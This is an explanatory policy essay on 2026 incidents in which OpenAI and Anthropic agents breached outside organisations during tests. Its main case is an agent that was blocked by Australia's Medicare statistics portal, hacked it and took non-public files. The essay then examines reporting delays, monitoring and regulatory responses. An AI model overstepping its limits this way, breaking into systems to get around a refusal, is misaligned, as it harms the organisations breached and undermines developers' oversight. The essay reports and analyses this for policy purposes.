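In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests since April. OpenAI then searched its older records and found more cases. It has told over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

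The best-documented case is in Australia, where an agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. When the portal blocked a request, the agent hacked it and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

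| Stage, in Australian time | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office on 19 September | 9 days |
| From the prime minister's office to the public on 24 September | 5 days |

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the country's cyber intelligence agency and took the portal offline that evening. The technical response was fairly quick once someone had read the email.

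The agency rated the incident "low" impact, which was reasonable for the data but didn't reflect that an AI agent had looked for a way around a refusal without anyone at its developer noticing. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the body best placed to see why this mattered, didn't hear about the incident for nine days, and then only after someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the institute, adding that "we will get asked when they were advised".

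The government also depended on OpenAI to learn that the breach had happened. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. He said OpenAI had waited so it could understand more of the facts. Reporting was voluntary, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* explains, so OpenAI had been trying to set its own standard.

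A reporting deadline would have removed only some of the delay. If the law had given OpenAI 48 hours from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard about 27 days sooner. The 54 days before 12 August would have stayed the same, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the hack. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and Kwon said this was how it managed to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. A government that wants early warning therefore needs to require monitoring as well as reports. Searching old records is a poor substitute, since OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to go through about 50 petabytes of data.

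California's existing reporting law might not have covered the Medicare case. Under the act, losing control of a frontier model is a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and a separate category covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent that quietly copies health statistics probably fits neither category. Limiting reports to serious harm saves companies paperwork, but it leaves out the near misses from which officials could learn the most about what is coming.

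### What Australia did next

Australia had received good advice months before it learned of the breach in September. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* warned government bodies that frontier AI increased the danger from known flaws and outdated systems, a combination it called a "vulnerability storm". It told them to fix basic security weaknesses and said they didn't need the most advanced models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. In late June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Australia, issued its most urgent warning yet about AI and cybersecurity, according to Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning*. The alliance's recommendations included replacing unsupported systems and rehearsing the response to a breach, Cyber Daily reports.

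The Medicare portal was the kind of system the advisory described. It was old, and the government already had a better-protected site for open data. After the breach became public, the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved there, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that the government also ordered departments to urgently review their outdated systems. This work would have been worth doing to guard against ordinary criminals too, so uncertainty about a takeoff doesn't explain why it hadn't been done earlier.

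The prime minister's department (PM&C) began a rapid review in September. In the *Terms of Reference*, it asked about reporting duties, who in government should tell whom, the obligations of AI firms, whether existing offences and penalties were adequate, and the security of government networks. These were sensible questions for an incident that a company had already found, but none directly addressed how anyone would find the incidents that companies miss.

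On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations without publishing the review's findings. One recommendation was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the government announced no new duty or start date. However, CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported the same day that Australia would require companies to report immediately when their models go rogue.

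Australian ministers announced plans for a regulator that would be able to penalise companies that break safety and security rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would assess models. The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm. The legislation should reach parliament in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Police had not opened a criminal investigation into the breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

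The breach was only one cause of this change. In 2024, a Senate committee called for an AI law, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. Ministers formally replied in April 2026 that existing laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks (Australian Government, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response FED*, 2026). They had changed course by July, when the prime minister promised national AI standards, two months before he learned of the breach.

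The summer was only a mild test of preparedness. The Australian hack was "not super-sophisticated", in Kwon's words, and did little damage. Nobody had to trace an unknown attacker or shut down a system that was still spreading. The delays are worrying mainly because a takeoff would leave less time. News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and an agent that took over a power network could do a great deal in that time.

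### Calls to slow down

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to pace the development of new models and warned about losing control of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. It was unusual for the heads of competing companies to ask for this together. With a shared limit, none of them would have to slow down alone, though the limit could also protect the current leaders from newcomers.

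Trump rejected the idea. He had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said "negative forces" were behind the new concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord he offered instead contains promises about audits and preventing models from hacking other systems, but it does not limit how fast companies develop new models.

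Some members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until a list of safeguards was in place. Neither proposal had become law by December.

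The Sanders–Casar bill would be hard to apply. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down, among other criteria. If meeting one criterion were enough, the agent that hacked the Medicare portal might already qualify as superintelligence. If a model had to meet all of them, officials could be unable to prove that it qualified until they could no longer shut it down.

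Australia has responded to the incidents by planning regulation, but it still wants AI companies to train models there, partly because it believes this would give it more "access and influence". That could be a good reason for a middle-sized country, which can't slow global development by itself. It also means the government has something to lose if its new rules drive companies away. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman declined to attend the October hearing and sent Kwon in his place.

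### Why hedging is politically hard

Public concern about AI was high at the US midterms, but much of it was about data centres in people's own neighbourhoods. Data centres and their effect on electricity bills are visible to voters in a way that a testing team or an unused emergency power is not. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. In the same month, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with the energy costs of data centres. The bills to halt dangerous models have not advanced as far.

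Budgets have a similar bias towards repairs after incidents and systems that are visibly failing. Cisco's *securing the nation* instead urges governments to fund cybersecurity according to how dangerous a failure would be. Cisco sells security equipment, so it has an interest in more spending, but the Medicare portal is an example of the problem it describes. The portal worked well enough to be a low priority until an agent broke into it. An audit had found Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to CyberMaterial.

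A minister may gain little politically from preparing for an unlikely emergency. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an emergency that requires a special response team. Over a three-year parliament, the chance of at least one is about 14% (1 − 0.95³), so a minister who funds the team has about an 86% chance of facing the next election having spent money on a team that wasn't needed. If the emergency comes later, a successor gets the credit. Britain's purchase of influenza drugs that were barely used led to an inquiry into wasted money, but a government that never buys a stockpile faces no such inquiry.

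Responsibility is also divided. Services Australia treated the breach as a website flaw because its job was to protect websites. In the first week, no one was responsible for asking what the agent's behaviour implied about OpenAI's other models. In the United States, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying in November against a special House panel on AI, to protect their own committees' authority. The four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force come from intelligence, consumer protection and competition, defence research, and federal personnel. None of them runs a department responsible for hospitals or for workers outside the government.

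A ministry responsible for one risk tends to plan for the future in which that risk is largest. A defence ministry will worry about a rival's breakthrough, and a labour ministry about gradual job losses. Even if both plans are sensible, they can conflict over open-weight models or computing power. Only the head of government or the finance ministry can weigh the plans against each other, and they have the least time to do it.

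Governments have sometimes got hedges through by attaching them to something more popular. The provision for the Pentagon's steering committee passed as part of the annual defence act, and members of Congress are trying to add new chip controls to the next one. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a cross-party group in the House, promises to help write AI bills and to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction. Attaching hedges to popular causes is a practical way to build support, but it favours measures that fit an existing budget or a rivalry with China. Income support for a sudden wave of unemployment has nothing equally convenient to attach to.

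### The case for choosing one course

Governments that have planned mostly for one future have some good arguments for doing so. A ministry with few specialists may achieve more by having them do one job well than by dividing them among several. Companies also invest more readily when policy is predictable. If American officials believe that a rival less concerned with safety will build advanced AI anyway, they could see keeping the lead as the best available precaution, because the leading country has more room to slow down later.

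Early rules can also be wrong. Colorado replaced its broad law two years after passing it, and the EU had to postpone duties that companies had already begun preparing for. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, points to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the firms they supervised. Such cooperation can adjust much faster than a statute. OpenAI reported to New South Wales within 48 hours, though no law required it to.

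The financial regulators in Clayton's comparison could inspect and penalise banks. OpenAI improved its reporting after a public scandal, while new legislation was under discussion, so its later conduct is weak evidence of how companies behave without scrutiny. The American argument for keeping the lead also depends on the country eventually using that lead to slow down, and the president has so far dismissed the reasons for doing so.

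China and Britain can defend their emphasis on adoption more simply. People who need better medical care benefit from useful AI now, and most of the work on skills and data would have some value even if capability later rose much faster. A government that emphasises adoption can also prepare for a takeoff. The policy's weakness is that changing course takes time. Australia decided in July to legislate, learned in September that an AI agent had hacked one of its websites, and heard in October that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting, but the bill won't reach parliament until 2027.
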